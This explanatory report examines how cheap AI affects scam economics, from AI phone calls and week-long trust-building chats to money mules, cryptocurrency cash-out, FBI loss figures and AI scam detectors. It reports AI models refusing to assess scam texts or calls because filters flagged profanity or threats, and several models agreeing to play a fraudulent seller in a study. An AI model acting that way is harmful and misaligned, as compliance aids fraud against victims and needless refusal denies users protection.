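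The researchers asked 240 people to play employees of a fictitious company who had access to confidential and public information, and the system then phoned them. Overall, 52 per cent disclosed something confidential. The share fell from 77 per cent among participants given no warning to 33 per cent among those given the strongest warning. Participants had no secrets of their own at stake, so real employees might well be more careful.

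Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning the participants had received. Multiplying these costs by the success rates gives an average of about 38 cents per call, including failed calls. The strongest warning prevented more than half of the disclosures but raised the caller's cost per success by only 66 cents, so anyone who earns more than a few dollars from a successful call would keep calling.

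People cannot reliably recognise AI callers by ear. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips of scam calls to 22 listeners and asked whether each voice was human. Eight clips had human voices, and eight came from a commercial speech generator reading the same scripts. Listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact score means little with so few listeners and only two synthetic voices, but the listeners relied on cues such as pauses and "um", which the researchers had put into both versions. The study measured only recognition, and a listener who mistakes an AI for a person may still refuse to hand over money.

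### Conversations over days

In a romance-baiting scam, workers chat with a target for weeks to build affection or friendship, then steer the target into a fake investment. The conversations make up most of the labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations and maps one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact and built trust, and the rest handled the investment stage, management, technology and money laundering.

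To find out whether AI could build trust, they had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46 per cent) and the human four (18 per cent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. The AI sometimes forgot a name or introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted its apologies.

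The human partners were a weak comparison because they were university employees with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity tool. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger, and ordinary scam targets have no researcher asking them to keep chatting. The experiment shows that an AI can sustain a friendly relationship by text for a week, which few people would have assumed two years earlier, but not that AI does this better than a professional.

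Gressel and colleagues do not give a cost per conversation. Insiders told them in late 2024 and 2025 that using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI provider for the same work.

A newer paper, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), measured the cost of much shorter conversations. Ten current AI models played a seller who offered free patio furniture online and asked for a delivery fee in advance, either the full $70 or $35 with the rest due on arrival. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, and 61 per cent ended with the buyer paying, which works out at 2.5 cents per payment.

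We can learn little about people from the 61 per cent figure, because the buyers were AI models too, told to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions. The test does measure the price of the labour and whether AI companies' models will supply it. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment on delivery, which left the buyer safe. But four of the models that went along with the scam cost under half a cent per payment. A scammer can choose among the models that comply, which are also the cheapest.

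At 1.5 cents per conversation and $35 per victim, talking to everybody who asks about the furniture breaks even if about one person in 2,300 pays. If a worker earning $5.47 an hour spent five minutes on each enquiry instead, about one in 77 would have to pay. Neither figure includes the cost of the account, the listing or a way to receive the money, which Squire left out of the experiment.

### Why small targets become worth attacking

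Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a more general argument about cheap labour. Like Herley, they observe that attackers have had to choose between crude attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few valuable targets. They expect AI to remove that choice by making careful attacks affordable on a large scale. In their model,

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

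Human effort keeps the cost of developing an attack high even when the group of potential victims is small. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is easier than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers concentrate on popular software. They also use the same crude method on each victim, such as locking files and demanding a ransom, because they don't have time to find out what each person would pay most to protect.

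The equation in their paper, which is about breaking into computers, applies equally well to fraud. Suppose a housing association has 2,000 tenants, and ten of them would each lose $300 to a convincing letter about their deposit. The scam is worth $3,000 before costs. No scammer with better options would bother if a skilled worker needed a month to learn how the association writes to its tenants. But if software can do that work for $50, the scam is worth running, and so is a similar one against the next association.

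To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues gave language models half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of what they flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found about 300, with under 70 per cent correct. The models could also pick out an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use but a search for number patterns would miss. Running the models on all the emails cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 70 cents per employee, while the conventional tool cost $1.50 in total. The extra expense was worthwhile if a stolen password would bring in more than 40 cents.

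The experiment assumes that the criminal already has the emails. The paper acknowledges that some of its attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but argues that prices are falling. A small 2024 model was already more precise at this task than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of the price. Mistakes also matter less to an attacker than to most businesses, since an attack that fails one time in ten still brings in nine-tenths of the money.

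### What a tenfold fall in attack cost does

Writing a spear-phishing email used to take 34 minutes, or about $3 of labour at the Russian wage. It now costs a few cents of computing. The full cost of pursuing someone, C, has not fallen as much, because scammers also pay for things that AI does not make cheaper. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they paid $70 to $100 for a social media profile with identity documents. If labour makes up nine-tenths of C, C cannot fall more than tenfold even if AI is free.

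A tenfold fall is therefore a reasonable case to put into the targeting rule. Take the worked example again, with a population of one million, a density of 1 per cent and G at $90, and let C fall from $10 to $1. (G would rise slightly too, because the scammer also spends less on viable targets, but the table keeps it fixed.)

| | C = $10 | C = $1 |
|---|---|---|
| G/C | 9 | 90 |
| Slope at the best stopping point | 11 | 1.1 |
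| Share of viable people pursued (tp) | 34% | 80% |
| Share of non-viable people pursued (fp) | 1.3% | 17% |
| Victims | 3,400 | 8,000 |
| False positives | about 13,000 | about 167,000 |
| Profit | $0.18 million | $0.56 million |

The number of victims rises 2.4-fold and profit about threefold, even though the emails are no more convincing and the number of viable people is unchanged. If the scammer approached only the same people as before, the lower cost would add about $115,000 to profit. The remaining extra profit, about $265,000, comes from pursuing people who were previously unprofitable to pursue. Most of the additional approaches fail, so people who would never pay receive about 13 times as many approaches as before.

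Lowering C has a larger effect when people are vulnerable to different scams. With C at $10, dividing the viable people among 20 scams reduces the share the scammer catches from 34 per cent to about 2 per cent. With C at $1, the scammer catches about 21 per cent of people divided in the same way. Much of the protection people got from having different weaknesses depended on labour being expensive, which is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' argument.

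A defence can offset the fall in cost by making viable targets rarer. With C at $1, reducing the density from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent brings the number of victims back to about 3,400. Reducing it to about 0.43 per cent brings profit back to $0.18 million. On this curve, protecting somewhat more than half of the viable people cancels out a tenfold fall in the scammer's costs. This assumes that AI does not also make scams more persuasive. If AI doubled the density to 2 per cent, the defence would have to protect nearly four-fifths of viable people to bring profit back to the same level.

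These multiples depend on Herley's assumed curve, just as the earlier ones did. In the earlier example, where half of all viable people carry a telltale sign, the scammer pursues only the people with the sign, whether C is $10 or $1. The drop in C saves the scammer money but does not change the number of victims. Once C falls below about 45 cents, it pays to pursue everybody, and the number of victims doubles. The AI emails, phone calls and short text conversations in these experiments all cost less than that, so in this case only the scammer's other costs protect the half without the sign.

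## Turning a deceived victim into money

Once a victim agrees to pay, the scammer still has to collect the money and keep it. This step, called the cash-out, has its own costs, which AI-generated emails and phone calls do little to lower. If those costs are high enough, cheaper persuasion adds little to the scammer's profit.

### Why password thieves need mules

Around 2010, criminals offered stolen bank passwords for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts. Florêncio and Herley set out to explain why in their 2010 paper *Phishing and Money Mules*.

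Their argument starts from refunds. Under an American rule called Regulation E, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any dishonest customer could send their savings to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive that, so they must be able to reverse or trace any payment that a customer can later disown. A thief with only a password can therefore move the money but cannot keep it.

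A thief can use a money mule to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In an example from *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who believes the transfer is part of a work-from-home job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which requires a signature and allows no reversal. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has then gained $8,100, and the mule has lost the same amount. If the mule cannot pay, a bank bears the loss.

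Mule accounts do not last long. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received a single transfer, usually just under $10,000. Herley puts the limit at one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. Stolen passwords were plentiful. One network of hijacked computers collected about 300,000 a year, and Cisco estimated that there could be 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft, and that a small fall in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce it.

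Phishers seem to prefer targets that are easy to get money out of. In 2007, 40 per cent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which lets strangers pay each other. The four largest American investment firms held far more money but together drew less than 1 per cent of attacks, apparently because it was so hard to move money out of their accounts.

The low price of passwords is weaker evidence. The prices came from advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed an actual sale. In earlier work, they had attributed the same low prices to the number of cheats selling worthless passwords. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs also objected that the main victims were small and mid-size businesses, which lack the protection consumers have. That changes who loses the money, but the thief still needs a mule. The 2011 paper lists five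 thefts from organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen.

A shortage of mules would make protecting people much less effective. Suppose a gang has 1,000 stolen passwords and enough mules for 100 transfers. If assistants protected half of the account holders, the gang would still have five times as many passwords as it could use, and it would steal the same amount, about $810,000. For the same reason, it would gain nothing from an AI tool that stole passwords faster.

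### When the victim makes the payment

Authorised fraud loosens this limit. A password thief cannot sign a form at a bank branch in the victim's name, but a scammer can deceive the victim into signing it. The victim then makes the payment irreversible, which was part of the mule's job. The argument from refunds also fails, because Regulation E does not cover payments that customers authorise themselves.

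Cryptocurrency makes scammers even less dependent on money mules, since the victim can send money straight to the scammer's wallet and no bank can reverse the payment. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total. Victims lost $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments alone. At just under $10,000 per mule, moving that much would have taken more than 700,000 mules.

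Victims also pay in other ways that are hard to reverse. They put $389 million into cryptocurrency kiosks, which accept cash. About 725 people reported losing $312 million, an average of roughly $430,000 each, in scams where couriers collected gold or cash. Gift cards suit smaller sums, and anyone who has the code can spend the balance. They were the most common form of payment among complainants aged 17 or under.

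Moving cryptocurrency is cheap. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, traced payments from addresses linked to romance-baiting scams and found that the criminals paid about 0.33 per cent in transaction fees, or about $30 on $9,000, compared with the mule's $900. Between 2021 and 2023, about $27.8 billion a year went into suspicious accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges, including $5.6 billion a year from Western exchanges. These totals are flows rather than victims' losses, and some of the money may have come from other crimes.

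The fees are only part of the cost, because somebody still has to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Scammers often use mule accounts for this, as Today's General Counsel describes in *Tracking Money Flow Through Crypto Platforms in "Pig Butchering" Scams*. But the victim's bank can no longer demand a reversal at this end of the chain, so these accounts may well last longer.

The more money scammers are able to cash out, the more both AI persuasion and AI protection matter. If 100 people would each send $9,000 straight to a scammer, protecting half of them halves the scammer's income, and persuading another 100 doubles it.

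The scammer also depends on the victim to keep paying. In romance-baiting scams, victims usually make several payments, each larger than the last, so stopping them after the first can save most of the money. In 2025, FBI agents notified 3,780 victims of fake cryptocurrency investments, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved the victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each on average.

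### Mule accounts today

Scams that use bank transfers still need mules, and faster payments have made mules more useful. In 2010, American banks could wait two business days before releasing an electronic deposit, and longer for one above $5,000. Money sent by instant transfer can arrive and leave within minutes, so the bank has to recognise the mule account before the money gets there.

Banks and police can still recover money if they hear about the fraud early. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million, or 58 per cent, of the $1.16 billion at stake. But these cases were less than 1 per cent of the fraud complaints it received.

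One bank account described in the FBI's report shows how a mule can be deceived and how a warning can make the account useless to the scammer. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired $1.3 million to the account. Its owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank now knew about the fraud and alerted the sending bank in time to recall the payment.

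Mules no longer look as scarce as they did in 2010. Through its registry of suspects, India has sent banks the details of more than two million accounts that received money directly from victims, according to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026). Florêncio and Herley had doubted that criminals could recruit even a third of a million mules a year. The Indian figure shows that recruiters can find very large numbers of people. It may also mean that accounts still become unusable quickly, since a gang that needs a new account for every payment or two will use many.

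Some accounts probably last longer, because a mule's transfers look ordinary one at a time, such as a salary-sized sum that arrives and leaves the same day. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a detection system in commercial use in which a language model explained to human analysts why an account looked suspicious. One account had received money from 97 people or businesses in 180 days and sent money to nine countries. An analyst confirmed that it was a mule account, although some of those payments may not have been stolen money.

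The table lists the prices researchers have found for each part of the operation, and what AI could do about them. Gressel and colleagues got the website and identity prices from interviews with scam insiders.

| | Price | What AI can cheapen |
|---|---|---|
| Social media profile with identity documents | $70–$100 | Writing the profile and forging images of documents |
| Copy of a trading website | A little over $200 | Most of the work, but there is little left to save |
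| Mule account | 10% of each transfer (2011) | Job adverts and messages to recruits, but not visits to a bank |
| Moving cryptocurrency | 0.33% (2021–2023) | Almost nothing |
| Turning cryptocurrency into cash | Unknown | Recruiting mules |

The mule's commission is the largest known cost at this stage for any sizeable theft. AI may help recruiters find more mules, which could lower the commission, but mules risk debt and prosecution and will want to be paid for that risk unless the recruiter hides it.

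### Scam compounds as businesses

Many romance-baiting scams operate from compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. According to Time, the United Nations has estimated that criminals are holding more than 200,000 people in such places.

A compound works rather like a business park. Its managers supply offices, dormitories, food and protection from the local authorities to several "online investment companies" that operate inside. The companies have human resources departments, training courses and written scripts, but they also use forced labour. Many workers came for what they thought was a legitimate job, and the companies hold them there through threats and debts, including one worker's bill for "breathing seaside air".

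The companies select targets much as Herley's model predicts. One trafficking victim described having to find out a new contact's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue. Once the target trusts the worker, a manager takes over and introduces the fake investment.

If AI took over all the work of making contact and building trust, only about 40 of the 300 people in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped would remain. The company would save on pay, food, housing and guards. It would also no longer need the large building full of captives that makes a compound easy for police to find and raid.

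Replacing the workers would remove much of the reason to traffic people, but it would also remove witnesses. Of the 145 insiders in the study, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors who could describe the operation.

The companies have reasons to wait before switching to AI, since their present method is very profitable and trafficked workers were cheaper than AI when the insiders spoke. But a short AI conversation now costs a cent or two, and even a romance scam that AI carried on for weeks would cost little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a victim may lose.

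### What investigators see criminals do with AI

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that all the scam operations the company had banned from ChatGPT that year used AI mainly to run existing schemes faster and on a larger scale. They translated messages and wrote posts, adverts and biographies for fake investment experts. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates organised crime, describes scam compounds using ChatGPT, DeepL and Google Translate to overcome language barriers.

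The scams in OpenAI's 2026 reports are also familiar, but in one of them software had taken over more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Paid adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It sent the men to Telegram, where automated replies and workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". Daily reports listed each man with a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

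Even here, OpenAI judged that targeted adverts were a key reason people responded, and that AI-written content did not seem decisive on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a more conventional network around the Cambodian city of Poipet. The network used ChatGPT to create fake personas, translate, forge documents and record its workers' debts and fines.

These reports probably understate how far automation has gone. OpenAI can study only the customers it catches. It can't see a gang that runs a free model on its own computers, and the most automated operations have the most reason to do that. Conversations meant to build trust are also hard to detect because they look harmless. When Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, including OpenAI's, none flagged any of the romance-baiting dialogues.

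OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. The company has an interest in a favorable comparison, and the number of uses is a poor measure of money lost or saved. One person checking a text message counts as a use, and so may a scammer writing a message that goes to thousands of phones.

### The FBI's figure of $893 million

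The FBI began tracking AI-related complaints in 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, so these figures depend largely on what victims noticed and chose to mention.

Victims can notice a fake video of a celebrity, but they can hardly know that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate messages. Consistent with this, AI-related complaints account for 7 per cent of losses to investment scams, which often use fake celebrity videos, but only 2 per cent of losses to romance scams. Yet Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting operations already use language models widely.

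The true share could therefore be many times higher. If scammers used AI at some stage in half of investment fraud by value, those losses alone would be $4.3 billion, or about a fifth of all reported losses. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most scammers did not use AI.

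Some of the $893 million may have been lost to scams that didn't use AI. A victim who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI, even if people had written every message. More importantly, the figure counts the whole loss in each case, including money the scammer would have taken without AI, and nobody has measured how much AI added to the losses.

### Have losses grown faster since AI became cheap?

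ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. The losses people reported to the FBI were already growing quickly by then.

| | Reported losses | Increase on previous year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

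Percentage growth was fastest before capable AI was cheap, but the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. The totals fit either a large effect from AI or the continuation of an older trend.

Part of the recent growth comes from people filing more complaints. HSToday reported 859,532 complaints for 2024. The number rose 17 per cent to 1,008,597 in 2025, while the average loss rose only 7 per cent. There may have been more victims, or victims may have become more willing to report. Between 2020 and 2024, by contrast, complaints rose only 9 per cent and the average loss more than tripled. The spread of cryptocurrency investment scams, which take large sums from each victim, probably explains much of that larger average loss.

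Losses in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency rose 22 per cent in 2025, while all other losses rose about 30 per cent, so cryptocurrency does not explain why growth continued. Some losses may also be counted twice, because the $1.4 billion lost to scammers who promised to recover stolen cryptocurrency can include what victims had lost in the first scam.

The experiments suggest that AI should have an effect on phishing. Losses that the FBI classed as phishing or spoofing rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, while the number of complaints fell by a third. More convincing emails could have caused this, but so could a change in how people or the FBI classify complaints. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Such a large rise in one age group while the total fell looks more like a change in record-keeping than in crime.

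Scammers can use the same AI against people in other countries, so losses there offer a rough check on its effect. Australia's reported losses rose by 7.8 per cent in 2025, less than a third of the American rate. If cheap AI is pushing losses up everywhere, something in Australia is limiting the rise, or something else is adding to losses in the United States.

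## How an assistant detects a scam and gets the user to stop

Scammers need their victims to cooperate until the money can't be recovered. An assistant can interrupt a scam at any point before then, but only if it recognises the scam and the user acts on its warning. Since 2024, researchers have often tested how well AI recognises scams, but very rarely whether people act on its warnings.

### Messages, conversations and calls

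One message is sometimes enough to identify a scam. A scam text about an unpaid road toll contains a false claim, a link and a demand for money. But "Hi Anna, are we still on for Friday?" looks harmless even when it comes from a romance scammer pretending to have the wrong number.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) collected about 175,000 scam texts that people had posted on Reddit and tested whether AI models recognised them as scams. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8 per cent of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 missed 6.9 per cent. The models did well on fake postal and toll notices and did worst on wrong-number texts. GPT-5 also refused to assess about 3.5 per cent of the texts because its filters flagged profanity and similar content.

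The researchers imitated someone who pastes a text into a chatbot, but allowed only a one-word answer. In real use, a chatbot can ask how the conversation began or look up the sender, so it may do better.

Following the whole conversation makes a much bigger difference. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested a system that reads a chat as it unfolds. Of the 278 test conversations, 128 were scams of eight types and 150 were innocent. The system caught 126 of the scams, compared with 32 when it judged each message separately.

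They also tried it on 83 real romance scams with a median length of 469 messages, after cutting everything that followed the payment. Judging each message separately caught 7 per cent of these. The full system caught all 83, half of them by the sixth message, long before the scammer asked for money.

The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did far worse on similar chats because they look for openly harmful content rather than deception.

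The romance collection contained no innocent conversations, so it doesn't show whether the system would have been equally suspicious of a genuine new friend. In the other test, the innocent conversations had at most 32 messages. Friends may exchange thousands, and a system that reassesses the chat every few messages could raise a false alarm each time.

Recognising a scam is also easier than judging how far along it is. *PreScam* (2026) organised 11,573 real scam conversations into stages and tested whether models could judge if each was nearing its end and predict what the scammer would do next. The models picked up some cues but struggled to follow how the risk grew. An assistant may therefore detect that a chat is suspicious but fail to predict that a request for money is imminent.

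An assistant can detect phone scams from a recording or a transcript of the call. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) compared the two on 100 calls. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model caught at least 96 per cent of scams from transcripts and 88 per cent from audio. The gap came mostly from content filters, which blocked calls with swearing, threats or police impersonation. Scam callers use all three, so these filters can prevent an assistant from detecting the scam.

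### How one detector works, step by step

Adnan and colleagues divide the work among several AI models:

1. One model checks each incoming message for links, phone numbers and email addresses.
2. If there are any, another model extracts them, along with the name of the company the sender claims to represent. The system then looks up that company's real website and contact details.
3. A detector uses the results to classify the message as a scam, spam or legitimate.
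4. After three messages, another model writes a summary of the conversation, including who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong, and every two if the threat looks high.
5. A second detector reads the summary and the latest messages and decides whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. If it is, a final model writes short advice in the user's language.

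The summary lets the system connect a claim made in the first week with a request made in the sixth. A simpler version that read only the last six messages caught 48 per cent of the romance scams. A model given the entire transcript at once did nearly as well as the full system, catching 98 per cent, but in a live chat it would have to reread the whole conversation at each check. This rereading may stop being a problem as AI gets cheaper.

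### Checks that do not rely on the scammer's words

A scammer can copy a bank's wording exactly, and AI makes this easy. The assistant can detect a scam more reliably when it can compare the story with information the scammer does not control.

Scammers often send texts that contain a bank's real name and web address but the scammer's phone number. An earlier detector, SmishX, often missed such texts when the company was not well known. Looking up contact details helped Adnan and colleagues raise the detection rate on 287 phishing texts from 91.3 to 100 per cent. The lookup also seemed to reduce false alarms in the conversation test, where the system wrongly flagged four of the 150 innocent conversations with the lookup and ten without it.

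Android can now make a stronger check on calls that appear to come from a bank. The phone checks the incoming call against the official banking app installed on it (TechRepublic, *Google Launches New Android Security Features to Fight Scams, Theft*, 2026). If the bank did not make the call, Android hangs up and alerts the user (Pogorelec, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, 2026). The check relies on the bank's own record, so it doesn't depend on how convincing the caller is. But the bank has to take part, and a scammer can avoid the check by posing as Microsoft or the police instead.

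Looking up links in security databases is much less reliable. The Reddit study checked the 31,288 links in its scam texts on VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 70 security products. Nobody had ever submitted 71 per cent of the links for scanning, and only about one link in ten had a warning from any product. An assistant that treated unflagged links as safe would mislead its user.

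### Why most warnings can be wrong

In their 2024 phishing study, Heiding and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect phishing, using 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every email that AI or human experts had written for the study, and its ten misses were all among the 53 everyday phishing emails that the researchers had taken from online databases.

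There were no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all 18 right.

The false-alarm rate matters so much because legitimate messages far outnumber scams. If one message in 200 is a scam, 20,000 messages include 100 scams and 19,900 legitimate messages. A detector that catches 97 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate messages would flag 97 scams and 199 legitimate messages, so about two in three of its warnings would be wrong. The table shows results for other rates.

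| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Scams flagged | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 15% | 97 | 2,985 | 97% |
| 97% | 1% | 97 | 199 | 67% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 199 | 67% |
| 93.1% (Llama 3.3) | 0.5% | 93 | about 100 | 52% |
| 97% | 0.1% | 97 | 20 | 17% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its level greatly reduces the share of warnings that are wrong, while catching the last 3 per cent of scams hardly changes it. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, someone who receives 50 messages a day would see a false alarm about every other day.

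Llama 3.3's rate of 0.5 per cent, from the Reddit study, is probably too flattering. The innocent messages in that test came from a collection of general conversations, which look nothing like a bank's fraud alert. False alarms are much more common when legitimate messages resemble scams:

- Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 innocent conversations that began as scams often do, such as a genuine wrong number or a real recruiter. Their system flagged five of them (6.6 per cent), including two of the ten wrong-number chats.
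- In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 legitimate messages, or about a quarter.
- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested models on conversations in which a real police officer summons someone. ChatGPT-4o flagged about 20 per cent as scams, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 66 per cent. (The paper gives half these figures because it counts false alarms as a share of all test items, half of which were scams.)

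Newer models may well do better than the ones Kim and colleagues tested. Specialised training can also help. After training on Korean scam calls and police summonses, a small Korean model wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent of the summonses. But it was tested on the same kind of conversation it was trained on. In the Reddit study, a version of Mistral trained on invented fraud transcripts flagged 60 per cent of ordinary chats as scams. Specialised training seems to work only when the examples resemble what people receive.

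An assistant can also reduce wrong warnings by looking only where scams are common. If it ignored messages from the user's contacts, and one in ten of the remaining messages was a scam, only about 8 per cent of the warnings from the detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be wrong. But it would miss scams sent from a friend's hijacked account.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the user has to do in response. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, reading a warning for five seconds costs about three cents. If one warning in three is right, that comes to less than ten cents per scam flagged. Calling the bank for five minutes after every warning would cost about $5 per scam flagged. Recipients would have ignored most scam messages and lost nothing. If one in 1,000 would have led to a $1,000 loss, flagging a scam message saves at most $1 on average. At that rate, short warnings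 are worthwhile, but long checks are worthwhile only when the user is about to send a large sum.

### Phones and chatbots in late 2026

Google and Apple now offer protections that range from a short warning to ending the call. Most of the warnings come from AI that reads text or listens to speech. Android's Scam Detection listens for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that the AI runs on the phone, never listens to calls with the user's contacts, and is off by default.

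In October 2026, Google announced "enhanced protection" for text messages, another optional setting. According to Pogorelec, it uses Gemini models in the cloud to assess conversations with unknown senders, and a smaller Gemini model on the phone checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them. Google promises that nobody, including Google, can see the messages its cloud models process.

Other Android features don't need to interpret language. If someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, Android warns them and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. They can end the call and the screen sharing with one tap. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes the pause as a way to break the "spell" of the scammer's urgency. Android also blanks out login and payment screens during screen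 sharing, and Google extended this to web pages in Chrome in October. These features should cause few false alarms, since people rarely have an innocent reason to show a stranger their bank account.

Apple's approach is to alert the app that handles the money. *Apple's new iOS 27 feature looks for signs you're being scammed* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Impersonation Risk Detection, which warns a supported app that a scam may be under way without sharing the data behind that judgement. According to Apple's documentation, the software framework for this, Trust Insights, supports only one signal, which indicates whether someone is probably coaching the user. The app can then ask questions or delay a payment.

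This could alert a bank to the phone call that prompted an authorised payment. But Apple warns developers not to treat an "unknown" result as low risk, since it means only that the system has found no evidence of a scam.

Like Google's call detection, Apple's feature is off by default, as Christoffel (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here's how to enable it*. The people who turn on such a feature are probably already more careful than average. Zahn, in *Apple iOS 27*, adds that changes to the setting can take up to 24 hours and that Apple has not named the apps that support it. If the delay also applies to switching the feature off, a scammer could not disable it by talking the victim through the settings during a call.

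A general chatbot still depends on the user to ask. An agent that handles payments could do more than any of these products, such as refusing to send the money or calling a relative the user chose in advance. Android's pause for banking apps, by contrast, lets the user continue after 30 seconds.

### What usage figures leave out

In *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* (September 2025), OpenAI estimated that people sent ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. Google says Android blocks or warns about over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. Both figures show that people encounter these defences very often, but neither measures money saved.

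Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a message is a scam is already suspicious and might have deleted it anyway. One person may also send several messages about the same scam. If one in 1,000 of the 15 million messages a month prevented a $1,000 loss, ChatGPT would save its users $180 million a year. If only one in 100,000 did, it would save them $1.8 million. OpenAI's published estimates don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

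Google's total includes ordinary spam, and most people who received the scams in it would never have paid. Google also cites a YouGov survey it commissioned, in which Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week. Android's filters may explain the difference, but the two groups may also differ in who they are, how often scammers text them, and what they recognise as a scam.

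The British trial of the 30-second pause provides the figure closest to a real outcome. Google reports that the feature helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them a significant amount. It does not say how many people saw the warning and carried on, how many would have hung up without it, or how much money was involved. A bank could test whether the pause reduces fraud by comparing later fraud reports from customers who had the feature with those from similar customers who did not.

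### Whether people act on warnings

Kim and colleagues tested AI warnings on 98 people who heard a staged call from a man claiming to be a prosecutor. One group heard the call without help. A second group received one warning when the caller asked about their finances. For the third group, an AI predicted at each stage what the caller would say next. Hearing a prediction come true is meant to make the warning more believable.

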